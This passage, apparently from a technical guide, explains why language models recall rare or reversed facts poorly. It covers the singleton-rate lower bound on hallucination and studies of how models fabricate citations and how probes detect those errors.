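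Training data can also state a fact often in one order and never in the reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When the facts gave the description first, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name 0.1 per cent of the time. When the facts gave the name first and the model was prompted with the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

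The cause is next-token prediction. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise", but not "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". When asked about celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33 per cent of the time. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and its post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. However, Llama base models, which had no post-training, showed the same pattern.

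Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the reversal curse survives training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in both orders. In controlled experiments reported in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), the gap nearly closed when both orders appeared in the training data. Counting the documents that mention a fact cannot detect this risk, because the count ignores which name comes first.

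### What persists in reasoning models

Rare facts are still a problem for current models, but the reason has partly changed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. The storage test gave a model the article's text up to the answer and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. The recall test asked four questions without the article, two in the article's original order and two reversed. The model had to answer each of the four correctly in most of its gradable attempts.

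Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent with it. The table covers only the facts each model had stored, and compares the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Model and type of fact or question | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled with reasoning |
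|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular pages | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, unpopular pages | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, original order | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reverse order | 74% | about 93% |

Reasoning almost removed the reversal gap for GPT-5, but a substantial popularity gap remained for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures do not show that frontier models have stored nearly everything on the web, because even an unpopular Wikipedia page covers a fairly prominent subject. Although the researchers excluded answers that were easy to guess, the article's text could also have given some clues to the rest.

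Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions and had trouble only with recall. But a model that hasn't stored the reverse might still find the right name by checking each option in the direction it learned. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that even models trained with methods that fix the reversal failure seem to store the two directions separately.

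Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with questions that need no intermediate steps. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of difficult questions was 26.2 per cent, up from 20.6 per cent without reasoning, so extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. Real reasoning helped more, because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When it invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

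Frequency also affects longer answers. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) gave GPT-5 factuality scores of 0.74 to 0.88 for popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. But a model can also omit facts instead of getting them wrong. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 39 per cent of the expected facts about the most popular subjects and 24 per cent for the least popular, but the share of its statements that were correct stayed between 75 and 79 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 was both less complete and less accurate on rarer subjects.

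The preference for common answers has weakened but not disappeared. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a bias towards popular options on multiple-choice questions in every model it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bias was weakest in reasoning models.

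Reasoning cannot give a model knowledge of events after its training cutoff, although the model may sometimes infer them. The OLMo study used a model that had only been pretrained, so it does not show how much reasoning narrows the gap between languages.

### Ranking a list of questions

These findings suggest a way to decide which answers to check first. It assumes that the model answers without retrieval, because retrieval makes rare facts much easier to get right.

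1. Write down the correct answer to each question, the main entity in the question, and any alternative names for either. Put questions about events after the cutoff at the top of the list.

2. Count the documents in an open corpus that mention both entities. This also works for closed models, because different corpora tend to cover the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the counts from five English corpora. If counting is impractical, use Wikipedia page views, but remember that they measure the popularity of the subject, not of the fact.

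3. Sort the questions from the lowest count to the highest and group them into tenfold bands, such as 1 to 10 and 11 to 100. A difference between 200 and 300 documents means little.

4. Within each band, move up questions with a much more common rival answer, questions that reverse the usual order, and facts that changed shortly before the cutoff. For a question in another language, count documents in that language, but treat a low count as weaker evidence if the names are similar in English.

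5. Ask the model about 30 questions from each band, several times each, with the same reasoning setting that its users will have. Record wrong answers and abstentions separately. If the error rate doesn't fall as the counts rise, the ranking is not working for this model.

With a few hundred graded answers, a logistic regression can replace the judgement in step 4. A simple version is

log-odds of an error = b₀ − b₁ log₁₀(n + 1) + b₂ log₁₀(m + 1) + b₃r,

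where *n* is the number of documents for the right answer, *m* is the number for its strongest rival, and *r* is 1 for a reversed question and 0 otherwise. The graded answers determine the four values of *b*. Suppose b₁ is 0.8 and b₂ is 0.3. A question with 999 documents for the right answer and 99 for the rival scores b₀ − 1.8. With 99 for the right answer and 9,999 for the rival, the score is b₀ − 0.4, so the second question ranks higher for checking.

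The ranking will still miss some errors. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a curve based on model size and topic frequency explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how well 16 models recalled scholarly references. A question near the bottom of the ranking is less likely to produce an error, but its answer may still need checking if a mistake would be serious.

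## Estimating the minimum error rate of a base model

A base model would invent facts even if every statement in its corpus were true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, meaning those that can't be worked out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, whose publication date of 1977 a model can learn only from text that states it. In arithmetic, by contrast, a model can learn the rules and apply them to new sums.

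Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, where, when and why. People write many such sentences, so a model that predicts text well must assign them some probability. If it generates one about a lunch that isn't described in its training data, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

### From writing to classifying

Writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Kalai and colleagues used this to find a lower limit on errors, through a test they call Is-It-Valid. Half the test statements are valid ones from the same source as the corpus, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can act as the classifier. If |E| is the number of possible errors, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The researchers proved that

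model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. A false statement that the classifier accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

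If the classifier rejects true statements, the argument depends on calibration. If 20 per cent of real text consists of statements that the model puts below the threshold, a calibrated model also gives about 20 per cent of its total probability to statements below it. True statements can account for only a little of that 20 per cent, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest has to go to false statements.

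The result also covers errors with other causes. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If both prompts are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

### Why the loss favours calibration

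Let A be the set of statements that the model puts above the threshold. Then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|,

where p̂(A) is the total probability the model gives to those statements and p(A) is their share of real text. Suppose p̂(A) is 0.9 and p(A) is 0.8. Now multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by a number *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is p̂(A) − p(A), or 0.1. Making *s* slightly smaller would therefore reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. At a minimum, δ is zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

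Anyone with access to the model's probabilities and a sample of its training text can estimate δ by comparing how often real and generated statements exceed the threshold.

### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

The Good-Turing estimate is a simple way to estimate how often facts missing from a corpus would come up, even though nobody can list them all. I. J. Good published it in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. It takes the share of items in a sample that occur exactly once as the probability that the next item will be new. This works because an item removed at random from the sample is new to the remaining items only if it occurred once.

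Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. Their singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. It is easy to divide by the number of distinct questions by mistake. If a corpus has a million birthday statements, with 200,000 people mentioned once each and 40,000 mentioned twenty times each, the singleton rate is 20 per cent. Dividing by the number of people would give 83 per cent.

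The number of people mentioned once indicates how many people the corpus has missed. The predicted errors concern those missing people, not the people mentioned once, whose birthdays a model could in principle memorise. In this example, about 20 per cent of new birthday statements from the same source would concern someone the corpus doesn't cover. The model's probabilities for that person would be the same whatever the true date was, so on average the classifier does no better than chance and is wrong half the time. Doubling that, as the inequality requires, gives an error rate of nearly 100 per cent on these statements.

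### The bound for birthdays

Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper combines these steps. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99 per cent over the random choice of answers and training examples,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | probability that the model gives a false answer, averaged over questions in proportion to their frequency in the training distribution |
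| sr | singleton rate |
| c | a question, such as "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" |
| E_c | the set of plausible wrong answers to question c |
| min\|E_c\| | the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364 |
| 2 | the largest number of valid answers to a question: the right date and "I don't know" |
| N | number of training examples, here statements about birthdays |
| ln N | natural logarithm of N |
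| δ | miscalibration, as defined above, with the threshold at 1/min\|E_c\| |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The formula gives a lower figure. For a million examples, ln N is 13.8155, so the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 0.1179. The second is 2/364, or 0.0055. This leaves

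0.2000 − 0.0055 − 0.1179 = 0.0766,

or about 7.7 per cent, before subtracting δ.

| Birthday statements (N) | Third term | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none, as the result is negative |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

The slogan is therefore a good approximation only for large samples and well-calibrated models. If δ were 5 percentage points, the minimum for a million examples would fall to 2.7 per cent. N counts only statements of the relevant kind, so N for birthdays can be small even in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

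Much of the shortfall at a million examples comes from rounding in the proof. The last step replaces two terms with a simpler expression that is never less than their sum. Keeping the two original terms reduces the third term from 11.8 to 3.9 percentage points and raises the minimum to about 15.5 per cent. For a hundred million examples, the minimum becomes 19.0 per cent.

It cannot rise much further, because the second half of the theorem describes a calibrated model with

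err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

This model memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it answers "I don't know" as often as the source of the data does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a hundred million birthday statements, its error rate is at most 20.1 per cent.

Kalai and Vempala's original bound cannot be used for birthdays. Its sampling term is smaller, at 7/√n for n training documents, but it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the bound drops by 82 percentage points. It works better for facts like what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, which have far more false alternatives. If half of the posts about such facts appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the posts of this kind that it generated.

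### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that each right answer is random and independent of all the others, but real facts often come with clues. A corpus that never states someone's year of birth may still mention when they left school, and twins share a birthday. A model that uses such clues can have an error rate below the bound. Day and month of birth fit the assumption fairly well, but occupations and nationalities do not, because a model can often guess them from a name or an employer.

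The estimate also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several ways, but the more immediate problem for an auditor is counting. If one page has "born on 4 March" and another has "her birthday is March 4th", a search for exact wording will count two singletons where there are none, and the estimated minimum will be too high.

A third assumption is that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. The researchers suggest that the error rate may be even higher when this assumption fails, but it could also be lower. If most users ask about celebrities, a model may get far fewer than 20 per cent of their questions wrong, even though the bound holds for the training distribution.

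The estimate also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one source. Developers break this assumption when they remove duplicates. If fifty newspapers print the same obituary, a filter that keeps one copy turns a common fact into a singleton. The singleton rate of the filtered corpus then overstates how often new text from the original source would concern someone who doesn't appear in the corpus.

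The bound is only a minimum, and the actual error rate is usually higher. The model that nearly attains the minimum recalls every fact after seeing it once, whereas real models such as BLOOM often fail to recall facts that appear in several documents. For capital cities, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound is uninformative, but models rarely get them wrong anyway. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) expect a low singleton rate for references, because authors and publishers list the same publication in many places. Models have nevertheless fabricated many references. The researchers suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database, a limitation that the singleton rate does not measure.

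### Why abstention removes the minimum

A system that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated. Suppose a model knows every birthday in its corpus and abstains on the other 20 per cent of questions, while the source of its training data always gives a date. The model puts all its probability on answers above the threshold, but those answers make up only 80 per cent of the real text. Its δ is therefore 20 percentage points, which cancels out the singleton rate and lowers the minimum error rate to zero.

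Pretraining discourages a model from answering "I don't know". When the corpus gives a date that the model could not have inferred, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9. A model that puts 99 per cent of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5. Adding abstentions to the corpus does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to abstain at the rate found in the corpus, which may differ from how often it lacks the answer.

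Post-training can change this, since the model no longer has to match the frequencies in the corpus. Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Whether post-training teaches a model to abstain depends partly on how developers score its answers.

Poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. They assume, like Kalai and Vempala, that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data cannot prevent this as long as it keeps innovating. The second assumption rules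 out anything a model could infer, such as the answer to a new sum. A correct answer of this kind is also an innovation, so the result is no reason to stop models from saying anything new.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination relates to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each model learned from 10,000 statements giving a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

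Errors rose with the singleton rate, as predicted, but an error rate of 50 per cent at a singleton rate of 100 per cent contradicts the simplified claim that the error rate is at least the singleton rate. It does not contradict the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and the models became less calibrated as singletons increased. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly, and they found that its coefficients varied widely between types of model and data.

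Another experiment changed calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training statements made the bigram models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations. The models became more likely to repeat statements they had learned well and less likely to produce doubtful ones.

The results were less consistent when the researchers fine-tuned neural networks on invented biographies. In one test with T5-small, about 28 per cent of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40 per cent. With two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide. All four networks were already pretrained, so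 the experiment does not test the bound on a large model's original corpus.

### Breadth and validity

Other proofs reach a similar conclusion without using calibration or singletons. In these proofs, a language is an infinite set of valid strings. The learner has a collection of candidate languages, sees valid strings from one of them and has to generate new ones from the same language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that an algorithm can always do this after finitely many errors if the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But their algorithm may end up generating only a tiny part of the language.

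*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most interesting collections of candidate sets of valid strings, a model cannot eventually generate every unseen valid string and nothing else. The result covers any system that writes one token at a time. Suppose one candidate set contains all the whole numbers, and each of the others leaves out a single number. If 7,003 has not appeared among the first million examples, it may be invalid or may just not have come up yet. Letting the model generate 7,003 risks an error, while excluding it may leave out a valid number. More examples will settle the case of 7,003, but other numbers will always remain in doubt.

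In general, if a model achieved full breadth without errors, an algorithm could identify the right language by comparing the strings the model can generate with the candidate languages. Earlier theorems by Gold and Angluin show that, for these collections, valid examples alone can never be enough to identify the right language.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much breadth the definition requires. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that later work by Kleinberg and Wei achieved a breadth of one half for every collection that can be numbered, still with only finitely many errors. One half is the best possible guarantee, because the examples may use up the other half and the model is not allowed to repeat them. Panigrahi and colleagues then studied collections too large to number. For any error rate above zero, they constructed a collection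 that an algorithm can generate at that rate but no lower. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) also requires breadth to be timely, and finds that errors can then be made rare but not eliminated.

These theorems are less useful to an auditor than the singleton bound because they describe what happens with unlimited examples and give no error rate for a particular model and corpus. They also concern strings that follow some unknown rule, whereas the singleton bound concerns facts that follow no rule. But they do show what extra information would help. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for any collection that can be numbered, a learner can achieve full breadth without errors if it also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. Pretraining provides no such labels, but feedback on wrong answers during post-training can.

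## How a model composes a reference that does not exist

Invented references usually mix fragments of real ones with guesses. One example from marketing contains enough recognisable fragments to take apart.

### One invented reference, field by field

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, for recent papers on RFM analysis. RFM analysis ranks customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model gave a complete reference to a paper that does not exist.

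| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Closest real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| First two authors | Chitturi, P., and Raghunathan, B. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a 2007 paper on emotions and product preferences |
| Other authors | Sciandra, R., and Sikora, J. | None identified |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", by Fader, Hardie and Lee (2005) |
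| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
| Year, volume, issue and pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | None identified |

The first four words of the title match the real one, and the rest is a stock business phrase. (CLV stands for customer lifetime value.) The first two surnames appear in the same order as on the 2007 paper, but both initials are wrong and that paper has nothing to do with RFM. Both real papers appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, not in the journal GPT-4.1 named.

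The numbers, which Niimi describes as fictitious, are good guesses. Two real articles from the journal appeared in volume 9, issue 3 (2008) and volume 14, issue 4 (2013). At that rate, volume 12, issue 1 would have come out in about 2010, and the first article in a volume normally starts on page 1. A reader who checked only whether the details were consistent would find nothing wrong.

Niimi concludes that the model merged several real entries. The evidence is that parts of the fabricated reference resemble those entries, since nobody outside OpenAI can trace the fragments to the training corpus. This evidence is fairly strong for the opening of the title, which is distinctive, and weaker for the surnames.

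### Why the format comes out right

Suppose a corpus contains ten million references, five of them to one paper. All ten million teach the model the format, but only five train it to connect that paper's title with its authors. The model may also forget the paper between appearances, but the format appears too often for that to happen.

The smallest models in *Predictable Confabulations* produced "template fabrications", which had the form of a reference but hardly any correct facts. Larger models fill in more of the template correctly.

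Generating one token at a time makes the problem worse because everything the model has written becomes context for what follows. Niimi requested a format that puts the authors first, so GPT-4.1 had written four surnames before it began the title. After "RFM and CLV: Using", the correct continuation was "iso-value curves", a phrase much rarer than alternatives such as "customer data". The common phrase probably replaced it for the same reason that Kaplan's name replaced Yi Tay's. The model then had to add a journal and a volume to a title that no real paper has.

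### One hundred references from GPT-4.1

In a follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 cited a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

Niimi measured how closely each reference matched the real one by converting both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the texts are identical. Across 81 references to real papers, similarity correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a proxy for how often the paper appeared in the corpus. Niimi reports that the model reproduced references almost word for word when the paper had more than about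 1,000 citations.

That threshold is easy to misread. The follow-up defines it as the lowest citation count in the near-perfect group, which was 1,248. It marks where near-perfect references start to appear, not a point beyond which every reference is right. The follow-up also lists four errors in references to papers with far more citations:

| Real paper | Citations | Real year | Year given | Other errors | Similarity |
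|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Generative adversarial networks" | 19,612 | 2020 | 2023 | Title, volume, pages | 0.914 |
| "Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks" | 12,218 | 2020 | 2023 | Last author, journal, volume, pages | 0.816 |
| "Switch transformers" | 3,143 | 2022 | 2023 | Most authors, journal, volume, pages | 0.864 |
| "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive" | 2,613 | 2021 | 2023 | Authors, journal, volume, pages | 0.829 |

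The last row also shows how lenient the similarity score is. Little but the title is correct, and the reference still scores 0.829.

Niimi's other main comparison splits the 100 references at the median of 818 citations and scores each from 0 for invented to 2 for completely correct. The average was 1.245 in the high-citation group and 0.725 in the low one. This gap is less informative than it looks, because a paper that does not exist has no citations, so all 17 invented references presumably fell into the low group. If so, the averages imply that only 12 of the 49 references in the high group were completely correct. Leaving out the invented references would raise the low group's average to 1.09 and shrink the gap from 0.52 to 0.16. The correlation of 0.75 does not have this problem, because it covers only real papers.

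The finding comes from a small sample, with one model, one field and only English-language papers. GPT-4.1 also chose which papers to cite, so any obscure paper in the sample is one it could name. A test that asked for the details of randomly chosen papers would probably give lower scores for the obscure ones. The citation counts date from October 2025, so they include 16 months of citations that the model could not have seen.

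### Some fields need more repetition than others

The parts of a paper's reference appear in the corpus at different frequencies, because many texts mention only some of them. A blog post may give the title and first author, but the volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. In a follow-up, Niimi tested whether these differences affect recall by checking seven fields in each of the 68 corrupted references.

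Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals were nearly always wrong for less-cited papers and started to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi calls this pattern hierarchical memorisation.

The year was an exception, as its accuracy had almost no correlation with citation count (r = 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from the period when research on the topic was most active. There is a simpler explanation in the prompt, which requested "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. The model may have copied that year or tried to make older papers look recent. In all four of the errors in the table, the wrong year is 2023. Repeating the test with a different sample year and without the word "recent" would help to settle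 this.

Those errors also suggest that the model fits later fields to earlier ones. The template put the year before the journal and volume. *Communications of the ACM*, which published "Generative adversarial networks", was on volume 63 in 2020, but GPT-4.1 gave volume 66 for 2023. It assigned "Switch transformers" to volume 36 of the NeurIPS proceedings, which had reached volume 33 in 2020 and 34 in 2021. Both volume numbers match the incorrect year, as in the marketing example.

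A high citation count can even contribute to an error when several famous papers resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, with largely the same authors. GPT-4.1 combined the 2014 paper's title with the 2020 paper's authors and journal, and added the subtitle "A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi calls this memory interference and compares it to a Hopfield network, an early neural network that stores patterns and can settle on a blend of two similar ones. The comparison is an analogy, since Niimi did not examine the inside of GPT-4.1.

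### Nine open models and 108,000 references

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tested the same ability on a much larger scale. They asked nine open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles. This produced about 12,000 references per model. A program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, and another model with web search rechecked any that did not fully match. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 of these automatic verdicts and agreed with 93 per cent of them.

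The table shows the percentage of correct entries for two of the stronger models when asked for 5 references and when asked for 15. A DOI is a code that identifies a publication.

| Field | Qwen2.5-32B, 5 references | Qwen2.5-32B, 15 references | Mistral Small 24B, 5 references | Mistral Small 24B, 15 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16.0 | 13.1 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Venue (journal or conference) | 39.8 | 38.6 | 33.2 | 25.5 |
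| Title | 45.8 | 40.2 | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Year | 43.0 | 40.6 | 45.5 | 33.6 |
| DOI | 54.9 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 20.4 |
| Whole reference | 10.5 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

Every model was least accurate on authors. This fits Niimi's finding that first authors are easy to recall if the errors are mostly among the co-authors, since one wrong co-author can make the whole field wrong. The years fit less well, because these models got the year right about as often as the title. This is further reason to suspect that the prompt caused GPT-4.1's trouble with years.

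Qwen's DOI result is odd because a DOI should be harder to memorise than a title. Chen and colleagues think the model memorised an unusual number of DOIs. But their program looked up the DOI first, so it may also have counted real DOIs attached to the wrong papers as correct.

Errors tend to occur together in the same reference. When Qwen was asked for five references, 10.5 per cent of those it gave were correct in all five fields, whereas fewer than 1 per cent would have been if the fields had failed independently. The model seems to recall some references almost whole and to guess most of the details of others. Differences between topics explain part of this pattern, as its accuracy on titles ranged from near zero on some topics to over 90 per cent on others.

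Accuracy fell as the models listed more references. The first two in a list were more reliable than the rest, probably because the models began with the papers they had learned best, and the error rate stayed roughly level from the third onwards. Those two make up a much smaller share of a list of 15 than of a list of five, so the longer list is less accurate on average. Someone who needs three references therefore gains little by asking for 15 and picking from the end.

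Citation style made no measurable difference, possibly because recall does not depend on format. The test was weak, though, because the models had to put every reference into the same five labelled fields, which would have removed most differences between styles, such as punctuation and field order.

### What probes detect in a false reference

A model's internal activity could reveal a false reference without a search. To investigate this, Chen and colleagues fed the references back into Qwen2.5-32B with each field marked, and trained a separate probe to detect errors in each field. They did not split any topic's references between the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising topics.

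They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong entry a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained for, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, so a probe trained on authors was almost useless for titles. Probes transferred better between fields in Mistral Small, so the sharp separation between fields may be specific to Qwen.

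The probes read each field after it was complete, so their scores do not show that Qwen could detect its own errors before making them. Some probes may also have relied on the wording. The year probe worked best at the second of 64 layers, where the activity still largely reflects the token itself, so it may simply have learned that some years are wrong more often than others.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had more success with a single probe for all kinds of invented detail. They used Claude with web search to label names, dates, citations and other details in long answers as supported or unsupported, then trained probes on the labels. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. Probes trained on one model could also detect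 errors in text from others.

The two results are compatible, because a probe trained only on authors need not learn the signals for a wrong title, while one trained on many kinds of error can combine several signals. The labels in the second study were imperfect, though. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unaltered details.

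### Suppressing selected neurons

Since probes cannot establish causes, Chen and colleagues also calculated how much each of Qwen's 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output while the model processed a field. They then searched for small groups of neurons whose contributions predicted errors. They repeated the search 20 times on random halves of the data and kept only the neurons selected in more than 60 per cent of the repetitions. The number left varied by field, from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles.

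Next, they had the model generate new references while they switched off the neurons for one field at a time. As a control, they switched off the same number of random neurons. They also tried multiplying the selected neurons' activity by four. These are the percentages of correct entries in the field whose neurons they changed:

| Field | Unchanged model | Selected neurons off | Change in points | Random neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 |
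|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | +6.5 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | +6.2 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | +0.6 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | −2.0 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | −6.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |

Switching off the neurons helped with titles and authors, made almost no difference to DOIs, and hurt years and venues. The average gain over the unchanged model, which is the relevant comparison for a user, was about one percentage point. Chen and colleagues emphasise a larger average gain of 8.6 points, but that is relative to switching off random neurons, which damages the model.

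Even the best gains could easily have arisen by chance. Each condition covered about 100 references, so an improvement of 6.5 points amounts to six or seven more correct titles. The interventions also affected other fields. Switching off the author neurons, for example, lowered title accuracy from 76.3 to 69.1 per cent.

Amplifying the selected neurons made every targeted field worse, which the researchers regard as their clearest evidence of cause. However, their random control only switched neurons off. Without a test that also amplifies random neurons, it is hard to tell whether the selected ones promote false references or whether any disturbance of that size would do similar damage. At best, the experiment identifies some neurons that contribute to errors in one model, but it does not offer a practical way to prevent those errors.

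### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Two studies of models' internal activity help explain why a model that cannot recall a paper often gives a citation instead of declining to.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) gave small Gemma models questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then analysed the models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Some components responded almost exclusively to known names and others to unknown ones, across all four categories. For instance, one "known" component was active for the film *12 Angry Men*, and an "unknown" one for the made-up *20 Angry Men*.

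The researchers then changed the strength of these components. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refuse nearly all of the 100 questions about unknown names in each category, and even a question about where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could make the model invent facts. The normal model declined to answer a question about a fictitious player called Wilson Brown, while the altered model described him as a baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

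The "unknown" component also appears to interfere with recall. It weakened the model's attention to the name, which weakened the mechanism that normally retrieves facts about it. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the components affected refusals in the chat model, so post-training probably used a signal that pretraining had already created.

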